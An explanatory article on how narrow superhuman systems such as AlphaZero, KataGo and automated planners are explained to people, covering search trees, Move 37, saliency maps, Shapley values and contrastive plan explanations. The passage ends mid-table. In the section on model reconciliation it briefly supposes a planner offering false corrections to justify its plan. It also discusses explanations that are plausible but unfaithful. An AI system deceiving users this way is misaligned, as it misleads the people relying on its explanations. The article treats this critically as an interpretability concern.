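# Explaining the decisions of narrow superhuman AI systems and how people refine their outputs

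## What these systems produce and what people ask them to explain

A narrow superhuman AI system outperforms the best people at one well-defined task and does little else. The best-known examples play board games. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, four games to one. Other systems of this kind draw up plans or arrange the large blocks on a computer chip. The answers these systems produce are often excellent but include no explanation.

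"Narrow" here can mean limited to a single game. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used one learning method for all three games but trained a separate copy for each, so the copy that plays chess cannot play Go.

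The evidence that a system is "superhuman" can be indirect. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against programs that were already stronger than people, rather than against people themselves. One was the chess engine Stockfish, to which AlphaZero lost none of 100 games. "Superhuman" also describes results over many games, and doesn't guarantee good play in any particular position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that learned to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

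### From a position to a move

Game programs have traditionally had two parts. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that a search function imitates the look-ahead that players do in their heads, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. In the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced, the score was a weighted sum of features that human experts had written down, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, so a person could at least read the terms of the sum.

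AlphaZero has no such list. A neural network takes the position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for every available move, and $v$ is the value, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The network's parameters, $\theta$, are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

The program chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations through many playouts. Each playout starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the path.

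What counts as promising depends on a formula. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the formula, which is known as PUCT. In slightly lighter notation, the search follows at each position the move $m$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_m = V_m + \frac{k\,P_m\sqrt{T}}{1+N_m}$$

$V_m$ is the average value found so far below the move, $P_m$ is the policy's probability for it, and $N_m$ is the number of playouts that have gone through it. $T$ is the total number of playouts through all the moves at that position. The constant $k$ (1.1 in KataGo) sets how much weight exploration gets. Rosin introduced the rule in 2011 and DeepMind refined it in 2017, according to *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020). The *Alphazero Primer*, in the documentation of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero, gives the same rule as Q + U,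 where Q is the average value and U is the exploration term.

In an invented position with three moves and 100 playouts so far, the square root of the playout count is 10, so the exploration term is 11 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | V | P | N | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.108 | 0.408 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 36 | 0.104 | 0.354 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.110 | 0.510 |

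The next playout goes through C, although the policy gave it only 5%. If that playout ends in a bad position with a value of −0.60, C's average over five playouts falls to 0.20, its total drops to about 0.29, and the search goes back to A. If the position were good, the search would keep sending playouts through C.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which at this point is still A. It chooses by visits rather than by average result because a high average over four playouts is not yet very reliable.

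Training uses the same search. AlphaZero ran 800 playouts per move in its practice games, and after each game the training procedure nudged the network's policy towards the search's visit counts and its value estimate towards the actual result. So some of what the search finds in one round of training is stored in the network by the next.

### A move, a score and a line

The person at the keyboard sees very little of this. A chess engine typically shows a recommended move, a score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and a main line, the continuation it expects if both sides play their best moves. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, who study how to put engine strategies into words, convert scores into winning chances with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

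$$\text{winning chance} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,cp}}$$

An advantage of one pawn, or 100 centipawns, converts to about 59%. The player can't tell from that number whether the advantage lies in a safer king or a better pawn structure. The main line is more concrete, but it follows only one reply at each turn, when a player usually has around 35 legal moves.

Strong players feel the gap too. Cui and colleagues quote Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, who said in a 2026 interview that players can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why". In the excerpts Lichess published, Anand estimates that following engine suggestions in an unfamiliar opening gets a player "60% of the way", without many of the details and finesses. He had made a related complaint that February in NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026),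 saying that a player who meets 20 or 30 new conclusions every day has trouble making sense of them. Anand has enough good moves but lacks reasons that he could use in an argument, or at the board once the engine is off.

Move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game against Lee, is the standard example of a strong move without a reason. DeepMind's chief executive recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that when the engineers inspected the program, they found it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. Fan Hui, a professional who had also lost to AlphaGo, wrote in a text on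 Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching.

The 1-in-10,000 figure that people often cite to explain move 37 comes from AlphaGo's policy, which first learned from the games of human experts, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good. In the formula above, with KataGo's constant (AlphaGo's own settings differed) and 10,000 playouts, a probability of 0.0001 gives an exploration term of at most 0.011. The move's selection must therefore have depended almost entirely on its average value. Bailey makes the same argument in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, saying that the move must have had a very high value to overcome so low a probability.

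That is a correct account of how the program chose the move, but a Go player learns almost nothing from it because it doesn't explain why the value was high. The forum post *what was so great about move 37* offered $50, perhaps $100, for a thorough written answer, and asked whether understanding the move takes extensive brute-force search. If it does, there may be no short explanation.

### Four requests that go by one name

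Someone who asks for an explanation of Move 37 could want any of four things, and a good answer that provides one can be useless to someone who wants another.

- Why this output? This is a question about causes: what in the position, or in the program, led to the move. The low probability and high value above are part of a true answer, and a dull one.
- Why not mine? A player who would have moved elsewhere wants a comparison. Often the best reply is a concrete line in which the player's own move turns out badly, and that line may reveal nothing general about the engine's choice.
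- What general idea lies behind it? Here the player wants something to take into the next game, a concept such as king safety that recurs across many positions. An idea can hold in most of them and still fail to account for this particular move.
- Where may it be wrong? This one concerns the system's reliability. The score is weak evidence, because it comes from the same network and search as the move, and a blind spot can distort both.

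The last request conflicts with the others. A fluent justification of a bad move will satisfy a user who wanted to know why the engine chose it, but also make the mistake harder to catch.

Cui and colleagues divide research on chess engines along partly similar lines, into work on the features behind a recommendation, work that extracts concepts, and work that generates commentary. They observe that concepts and commentary mostly serve to justify why a move makes sense, and only secondarily to improve play. Commentary can be plausible, in that it convinces a person, but unfaithful, in that it has little to do with what the engine computed to reach its decision.

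### Explaining from outside and from inside

Methods also differ in what they examine. A black-box explanation uses only a system's inputs and outputs. A researcher might remove a pawn, run the engine again and compare the two scores, or force the engine to evaluate a move it did not choose. This works on any engine, even one whose code is secret, and tests the whole system, including its search. However, two quite different internal causes can produce the same outputs, and more queries won't distinguish them.

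The alternative is to read activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute when turning a position into a policy and a value. A researcher with access to the network can check whether a layer carries information about, for example, an exposed king, although finding that information does not show that the network uses it. But each set of activations comes from a single evaluation of one position, and the system bases its move on a great many evaluations.

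The search tree falls between the two. It consists of ordinary moves and positions that any player can read, and engines can print parts of it, so black-box methods can make some use of it too. But the whole tree is too large for anyone to read. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, or nearly five million at a minute per move. That was a small search for the time, when Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second.

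### Michie's three criteria

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), the British AI researcher Donald Michie listed intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside making information more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper. In 1988 he turned this aim into three criteria, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned so that a person performs measurably better than they would after studying the data alone.

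AlphaZero easily meets the weak criterion but fails the strong one, because everything it learned is in $\theta$. Whether an added explanation could bring such a system up to the ultra-strong level is an open question in most domains, but an experiment can settle it, which is the main attraction of Michie's scheme. The comparison with unaided study is important because chess players improve by going through games anyway. An explanation has to help them more than spending the same hours on the same games without it.

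Muggleton and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Their participants could not work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply a definition of it from a logic-learning program. Later results are more mixed. Lun Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found, using simple two-person games, that a machine-learned theory helped people when it stayed within a "cognitive window", roughly the limits of what they could take in and use. People given theories outside that window did significantly worse than those who had learned alone.

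Readers' approval of an explanation doesn't reliably show that it helps them learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared self-study with explanations generated by a language-model pipeline and concise explanations written by experts. The experts' explanations helped learners who started out stronger. The generated ones did not help, despite higher quality ratings. All these tasks are far smaller than chess or Go, and it's unclear how well the numbers would apply to those games. The possibility of harm seems more likely to apply than the benefits, since an explanation of a superhuman move can easily be more than a player can absorb.

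Taken strictly, the ultra-strong criterion includes the strong one, so the explanation has to be symbolic. That requirement seems unnecessary for game players, because people might learn from a well-chosen set of positions even though it isn't a theory.

### Knowing everything the program knows

Michie's highest criterion requires that people learn something from the machine. In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, challenged readers to know everything that the best available Go program, then KataGo, knows about Go. The understanding had to apply to the current best program, although Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding any program that had been the best at some point after the challenge began.

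Someone who met the challenge could predict how the program would respond to a new counter-strategy, such as an opponent copying its moves, without running it. They could also write a new program that plays just like the original without copying its parameters. Filan's larger concern was that developers are building ever more general neural networks without understanding the computation inside them. Go seemed a good place to practise, partly because Go programs plan ahead as well as recognise patterns.

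Many commenters thought the challenge close to impossible, and much of the argument was about what "know" means. One objected that a program's knowledge might be a weighted combination of 20,000 board features, with no reason the weights should compress into anything a person could hold in mind. Another proposed predicting every move the program makes as a concrete standard, but running a second copy of the program would meet it. Commenters were more receptive to modest versions of the challenge. Several could imagine a question-answering tool that explains any position on request, even if no human ever held all the answers at once.

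Search makes the problem harder. A commenter imagined a Go program whose only instruction is to train for a million years and then play. Before it starts, the program would know less about Go than a casual player, yet it would win. Filan replied that a program may know different things at different times, so the task would be to find what it always knows, plus a quick way to determine what it knows at a given moment. A critic objected that knowing something means having a model of the world from which one can easily extract it, so a training procedure that applies the rules of Go doesn't know them, just as a sorting algorithm doesn't "know" how to sort. Filan agreed that a better definition was part of the work, and guessed that the whole project would take at least ten person-years.

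*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo's policy network is competitive with top professionals even without search. This suggests that much of KataGo's skill is stored in the network, where researchers can look for it, and training keeps adding results of the search to the network. But someone who understood only AlphaGo's policy network, even perfectly, would not have predicted Move 37. The reasons that move was good lay in the lines of play that followed it and the evaluation of the positions they reached.

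## Showing which parts of the input mattered

Researchers can repeat the black-box test on every piece on the board, removing one at a time and running the engine again. Shading each square by the size of the change in the engine's output produces a saliency map, a picture of how much each part of the input affected a decision. This technique is called perturbation saliency.

The procedure is much the same in chess, Go and video games. A researcher records the value the system gives each available action, changes one part of the input (for example, by removing a piece or blurring a patch of the screen) and runs the system again. The researcher then turns the difference between the two sets of values into a score for that part, restores the original input and moves on to the next part.

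Methods differ mainly in what change they measure after altering the input. Iyer and colleagues (2018) use the drop in the chosen action's value, $Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s',\hat a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the altered state and $\hat a$ is the action the system chose. Greydanus and colleagues (2018), working on Atari video games, measure how much the value of the whole state changes, or how much the whole policy does.

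*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position where these measures go wrong. White's best move is Bb6, a bishop move that traps a black rook and queen, and it works because a white knight protects the bishop. The white queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every white move far worse, so both earlier methods highlight it. Removing a black pawn on c6 changes the policy by making a different move, Bb4, more attractive, although the pawn has nothing to do with why Bb6 is good.

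### SARFA's two corrections

The alternative that Puri and colleagues propose is SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It first converts the action values into shares that add up to one, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

This is specificity. If a removal lowers every action's value equally, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero.

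For relevance, SARFA drops the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining ones ($P_{\text{rem}}$) and measures how much they have shifted. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{KL}=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

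The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Here is an invented version of the Bb6 position with only three moves, and values in pawns.

| Piece removed | Bb6 | Bb4 | Quiet move | Share of Bb6 | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.876 | | | |
| White knight | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 1 | 0.76 |
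| White queen | −6 | −11 | −8 | 0.876 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black pawn on c6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.269 | 0.37 |

With the pawn on the board, the exponentials of the three move values are 20.09, 0.14 and 2.72, so the share of Bb6 is 20.09 / 22.94, or 0.876. Removing the pawn raises the value of Bb4 to 4 and lowers the share of Bb6 to 20.09 / 77.40, or 0.259, so Δp is 0.616. Bb4's share of the total for the other two moves rises from 0.047 to 0.953, which gives a divergence of 2.715 and a K of 1 / 3.715, or 0.269. The harmonic mean of K and Δp is 0.37.

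Removing the knight makes Bb6 lose exactly the same share but doesn't affect the other two moves, so the knight scores 0.76. Under Iyer and colleagues' measure, the knight would score 3, the pawn 0 and the irrelevant queen 9.

The pawn still scores about half as much as the knight, so the relevance term reduces the error without removing it. A map's shading also depends partly on the unit used for the values, which has nothing to do with chess. Expressing the same values in centipawns makes the exponentials so extreme that the knight scores 1 and the pawn almost 0.

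### What the maps did for players

Puri and colleagues showed forty chess players, rated 1600 to 2000, fifteen puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle appeared either alone or with a saliency map from one of three methods.

| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
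| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text calls the Iyer maps marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own table. There are no margins of error either.

The gain of nearly 16 points for SARFA is encouraging, but I read it as the effect of a hint, since the method builds each map around the engine's move, which is the solution. A player who knows which three pieces matter has much less to search. Michie's ultra-strong criterion would require players to solve later puzzles better without maps, which the study didn't test. The harm from the other maps seems at least as important, since players did 16 and 32 points worse with them than with no map.

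A second test used 100 puzzles in which three experts, all rated above 2200, marked the pieces that mattered for the right move. SARFA matched their majority verdict better than the two older methods did. But Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's. It therefore tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

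Puri and colleagues list further limits. SARFA can't mark an empty square, although an open file is often the reason for a move. It also removes pieces only one at a time. If two rooks guard the same square and one is enough, removing either changes nothing, so both score zero.

### Sharing the credit among pieces

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give credit to both rooks. A piece's Shapley value is the change in the evaluation when that piece is added to the board, averaged over every order in which the pieces could be added one by one. Suppose White's winning chance is 0.8 with at least one of the rooks and 0.5 with neither. The first rook added raises it by 0.3 and the second adds nothing. Each rook comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.15.

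Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies this to engine evaluations, after converting centipawns into winning chances with the Lichess formula. For $n$ pieces other than the kings, the value of piece $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of those pieces, $S$ is any subset without piece $i$, and $f$ is the engine's estimate of White's winning chance with only those pieces and the kings on the board. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before $i$. All the values add up to the difference between the engine's evaluation and 0.5, the score for two bare kings.

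Unlike SARFA's scores, these values can be positive or negative. In one of Spinnato's positions, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate that White would otherwise have on several of the reduced boards. In another, a free white rook is worth 0.56 and a hemmed-in black rook only 0.32.

Each piece can be present or absent, so an exact calculation for $n$ pieces must evaluate $2^n$ boards. That is 16,384 boards for 14 pieces and more than a billion for the 30 non-king pieces of the starting position. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which takes around five minutes on a laptop-class chip, and above that samples at most 10,000 boards.

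Many of these boards could never arise in a game, and some are illegal. For example, removing a black pawn that shields its king from a bishop can leave Black in check on White's turn. Spinnato then gives the move to the other side and, if the board is still illegal, scores it as a draw at 0.5. Both fixes can distort the result. Switching the turn gives one side a free move, and the draw score is worse. If White is a rook ahead, at about 0.86, and removing a black pawn leads to the draw score, White's chances appear to drop by 0.36, as if the pawn had been helping White. That is only one term in a large average, but the problem affects pieces that shield a king most, and those are often the ones a player wants to know about.

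*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It defines a piece's value as the engine's score with the piece minus the score without it, and skips pieces whose removal would make the board illegal. About 1% of values could not be computed, some because Stockfish's results varied between runs. A network trained on over 12 million of these values predicts a piece's value without further engine calls, with an average error of about 0.65 pawns. It values one black bishop on g7 at 4.53 pawns and another on the same square, with an open diagonal, at 9.50. A predictor that saw only the type of piece and its square valued both at 5.39.

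Their number measures the effect of removing one piece from the current board, while Spinnato's Shapley value averages the piece's effect over boards that may look nothing like the current one. Spinnato warns readers not to confuse the two, or to assume that a high value means a player should move the piece. He didn't run a study with learners.

Work on other agents offers a way to avoid unnatural boards. *ReShap* (2026), which applies Shapley values to agents with many input features and many actions, defines the effect of missing features using the states the agent is likely to visit given the remaining features. That would be hard in chess, where most middlegame positions have few similar positions to average over. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes the features that influence an agent's behaviour from those that influence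 its expected return. Spinnato's method deals with expected return, so it can show why White stands better without showing why White should play Bb6.

### Fitting a simpler model

A surrogate model is a simple model that a researcher fits to an engine's outputs and then interprets instead of the engine. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) sampled 100,000 positions and recorded the evaluation that Stockfish's neural network gave each one without search. They then fitted a weighted sum of the concepts in Stockfish's older hand-written evaluation to these evaluations.

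The paper reports that this sum explained less than 50% of the variation in the network's scores. The Shapley values in its table should add up to the share explained, but they total about 0.75. I can't reconcile the two figures, but either way the surrogate leaves a substantial part of the variation unexplained.

This makes the weights easy to misread. King safety contributed 0.019 to the explanation of the network's evaluation and 0.086 to that of the hand-written one. The network has probably learned a different and better version of the concept, because its evaluation of attacks was often more realistic when Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two disagreed. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the network neglects the king. Surrogates do better with broad averages. One fitted to piece counts recovered values close to the textbook ones of five pawns for a rook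 and nine for a queen.

In his thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) also fitted a surrogate to the saliency maps themselves. The game was Breakthrough, in which each side tries to get a piece to the far row. The surrogate predicted a piece's saliency from facts such as its row and whether it was the side's most advanced piece. Row had the strongest influence, which fits the aim of the game. But such a surrogate inherits any fault in the maps, and it can predict them very accurately even when they are unfaithful to the agent.

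### Stories that experiments do not confirm

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object to what people conclude from saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. Forty used a map to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some common explanations by changing the game itself instead of the pixels. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and successful agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. When they shifted the bricks, the highlighting faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle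 as well did not restore the pattern.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Tampering with the score reduced the agent's rewards, which confirmed that the score mattered. But different kinds of tampering reduced them by different amounts, while the saliency maps stayed almost the same. Another hypothesis, that the agent watches nearby enemies more closely, also failed, because measurements showed almost no relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then need separate tests.

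In chess, removing a piece changes the actual position, so it is a more meaningful intervention than blurring pixels. But it also changes several things at once, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. Removing the knight in the Bb6 position takes away both the bishop's protector and about three pawns' worth of material. The large score therefore supports the claim that the knight mattered, but doesn't show that it mattered *because* it protected the bishop. A better test of that explanation would be to move the knight to a harmless square from which it no longer protects b6.

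Huber and colleagues offer a partial reply. They note that Atrey and colleagues still relied on inspecting maps by eye, and propose an automatic test that hides the whole screen, uncovers the most salient pixels first, and measures how quickly the agent's original preference returns. They compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. When they hid pixels with black, SARFA best recovered the preference for the chosen action in three of the games. When they used random noise instead, randomly generated maps beat every method in two games. Retuning SARFA for noise improved its results with noise, but it then did little better than chance with black. So the maps do carry information about the agent, but only about how sensitive it is to one kind of change.

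More recent work has not resolved these objections. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents its measurements of agents' attention patterns as a move from exploration to systematic measurement. That addresses the objection about subjectivity better than the one about causes. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) still consider the latter open, because nobody knows the true mechanism to check a map against. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that reproduces 64 games exactly and lets researchers trace influences through every part. So far they have traced only the path from joystick to screen. Their program also exposes only the console's mechanism, so a neural network playing on it would be as opaque as before.

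### Reasons that are not on the board yet

Even a faithful map has an important limit for systems that search. The engine's score after a piece is removed reflects the moves it predicts will follow, but the map assigns that score to pieces in their current positions.

The piece a position depends on now can differ from the one that will decide the game. Pálsson took the piece that eventually won each game of Breakthrough and measured its saliency four plies earlier (a ply is one player's move). Of seven methods, removing one piece at a time gave this piece the least weight, while sampled Shapley values were among the best. Yet removal was good at finding pieces that the position depended on. Deleting its top-ranked piece from positions that the player won 90% of the time cut the win rate to 50%.

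A good map may highlight the right pieces without showing why they matter. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and SARFA highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The king has to capture the queen, the rook then gives mate on h5, and the bishop covers the escape square g6. The map doesn't show the order of the moves or the forced reply, and SARFA cannot highlight an empty square like g6. A strong player will see the rest at once, but a weaker one still has to work out the moves.

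Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, write that nobody can judge a move's quality from the current board alone, so they compare positions several moves later. Move 37 is an extreme case because its value depended on stones that neither player had yet placed, and a saliency map could have shaded only the three dozen or so already on the board.

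## Comparing the chosen move or plan with an alternative

A line of moves can show what a saliency map leaves out, but it may not answer the person's question, because someone who asks "why this move?" usually has another move in mind. For example, an engine might recommend castling and print a main line that ends in a comfortable position. If the player wanted to take a pawn with the queen, that line doesn't show what is wrong with taking the pawn.

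Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, tell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked him why he robbed banks, he answered, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he robbed anything at all. A contrastive explanation avoids this confusion by naming the alternative, which researchers call the foil.

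Krarup and colleagues also tested how often people want such a comparison. Fifteen participants watched videos of computer-made plans in three scenarios and asked 168 questions, 157 of them beginning with "why". The paper classes about 90% of the questions as contrastive, which is generous because in 75 cases the alternative was simply leaving an action out of the plan, and almost any "why" question fits that pattern. The alternative was a different action at the same point in only 35 cases. The result also applies to people who already know the planner's rules. When engineers automated drilling, users first asked general questions about the planner's model, and moved on to particular actions only once they trusted it.

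### Questioning the search tree

An engine that uses MCTS has already examined alternatives to its chosen move, and the search tree holds the results. In *Explainable Search* (2020), Baier and Kaisers argue that explanations of such programs should describe these possible futures. They then built tools for the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough in *Towards Explainable MCTS* (2020).

The tools reduce the search tree to the few positions relevant to a question, then summarise what the search found below each one. The tree contains each alternative move's visit count and average value, as well as the opponent's replies. A refutation is a reply, or a longer line of play, that shows the move is bad.

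Take an invented position in which White can castle or take a pawn with the queen. After 1,000 playouts the tree contains these figures:

| Move | Policy | Visits | Average value | Most visited continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.70 | 940 | 0.15 | Both sides develop their pieces |
| Queen takes pawn | 0.30 | 60 | 0.00 | Bishop attacks queen, queen retreats, knight attacks queen and rook together |

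The capture fails three plies later, when the knight's double attack wins the rook. The first 40 playouts through the capture did not include the double attack and averaged 0.30, while the next 20 included it and averaged −0.60. The average over all 60 is (40 × 0.30 − 20 × 0.60) / 60, or 0.00.

The capture is worth about −0.60 against a good opponent, but its displayed value is 0.00 because that figure includes playouts from before the search found the double attack. A player who reads only the values would therefore think the capture is just slightly worse than castling. The visit counts are a better warning, but the player needs the three-ply continuation to see why the capture is worse.

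Baier and Kaisers' "why not" command shows this kind of comparison. It prints the main line and the line that would follow the user's move, then compares how often certain events occur in the playouts below each, such as the loss of a particular piece. In the invented position, White loses the rook in 20 of the 60 playouts after the capture. The designers have to choose these events in advance. (A system called BinProp puts contrasts between chess moves into words.)

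The player may still wonder whether the queen had a better retreat. An "explore" mode lets the user step down the tree to that position and ask the same questions there. Three further commands let the user change the search before settling on a move:

- "Think about" spends extra playouts on the user's move. If another 140 go through the capture and all return −0.60, its average falls to −0.42 and castling remains the choice. If the queen does have a safe retreat, the average should rise instead.
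- "Expect response" repeats the search on the assumption that the opponent always meets one move with a particular reply. A user who sees an obvious recapture can supply it at once.
- "Search together" pauses the search at positions it visits often and asks the user what to play there.

The program treats the replies that users supply as fixed, so the search can't correct a bad one. If a user insists on a refutation that doesn't work, a good move will look worse than it is. Baier and Kaisers leave softer forms of guidance and all user testing to later work. They argue that users should be able to intervene because neither the user nor the program is always right. A beginner will mostly rely on a chess program, but a grandmaster may have good reasons to disagree with it.

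These explanations have one clear advantage over saliency maps because the lines they show are part of the computation that produced the move, but they aren't a complete account of it. Two runs of the same program can build different trees, and a low visit count may mean only that a move's first few playouts went badly. In a program like AlphaZero, a player can use the tree to find the position that decided the choice of move, but not to learn why the network rated that position highly.

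### Adding the user's alternative and replanning

Automated planners work out a whole sequence of actions in advance. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of available actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, effects, which add facts to the state or delete them, and a cost. Performing action $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state

$$s'=(s\setminus \text{del}(a))\cup \text{add}(a)$$

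A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan has the lowest possible cost.

Suppose a van has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. The planner and the human dispatcher have different models of the job:

| Action | Planner's model | Dispatcher's model |
|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | 1 minute | 1 minute |
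| Drive by the ring road | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Fetch a toll tag | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cross the bridge | 3 minutes, needs a toll tag | 3 minutes, no tag needed |
| Unload the parcel | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

The planner sends the van by the ring road, which takes 8 minutes. The dispatcher asks why it doesn't cross the bridge.

Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by turning the foil into a constraint. Here, the plan must include crossing the bridge. The software adds this constraint to the planning problem, runs the same planner again and shows the two plans side by side with their durations. The new plan is to load the parcel, fetch a tag, cross the bridge and unload, which takes 10 minutes. The dispatcher can now see that the bridge plan takes two minutes longer because of the trip for the tag.

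In the paper's example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, store pallets in a plan that takes about 20 minutes. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes in, although Jerry won't need it until near the end. A user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. The plan with that delay takes 7.5 minutes longer because Tom is then in Jerry's way. The user couldn't have learned from the original plan or its duration that the early start kept the route clear.

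The constraint only removes options, so every plan that satisfies it is also valid for the original problem. If the planner is optimal, the constrained plan therefore can't be better than the original, but many practical planners aren't optimal. Krarup and colleagues tested a planner with 840 randomly generated questions about twelve problems from planning competitions. On the harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original. In the most striking case, a constraint shortened a plan of about 256 time units by 85, or a third. Asking "why not?" can thus reveal a planner's mistake, much as engineers can find improvements when they revise a machine-made chip layout.

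For 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan within the time limit. In those cases, the user can't tell whether the alternative is impossible or just difficult to find.

In a separate study with 20 volunteers, half saw two plans with their differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the plans. The first group typically answered "somewhat agree" to statements that the explanations were satisfying, while the second group was typically neutral. The study didn't test whether the highlighting helped anyone understand the plan better. Some participants wanted the logic behind an action or an argument for it, which a second plan doesn't supply.

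### Correcting the user's model

The dispatcher's question arose from mistaken beliefs about the bridge, so another approach is to correct those beliefs directly. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the planner's plan optimal in the user's own model. If $\pi^*$ is the planner's plan, $E$ is a set of corrections and $\widehat{M}$ is the user's model after them, the task is to

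$$\text{minimise } |E| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi^*,\widehat{M})=C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

Here $C(\pi^*,\widehat{M})$ is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\widehat{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Every correction has to be true in the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this condition, a planner could use false corrections to justify its plan.

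The dispatcher is wrong about three things. If a changed duration counts as one correction, the search starts with single corrections and then tries pairs:

| Corrections | Ring road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| The bridge needs a tag | 9 | 7 |
| Fetching a tag takes 5 minutes | 9 | 6 |
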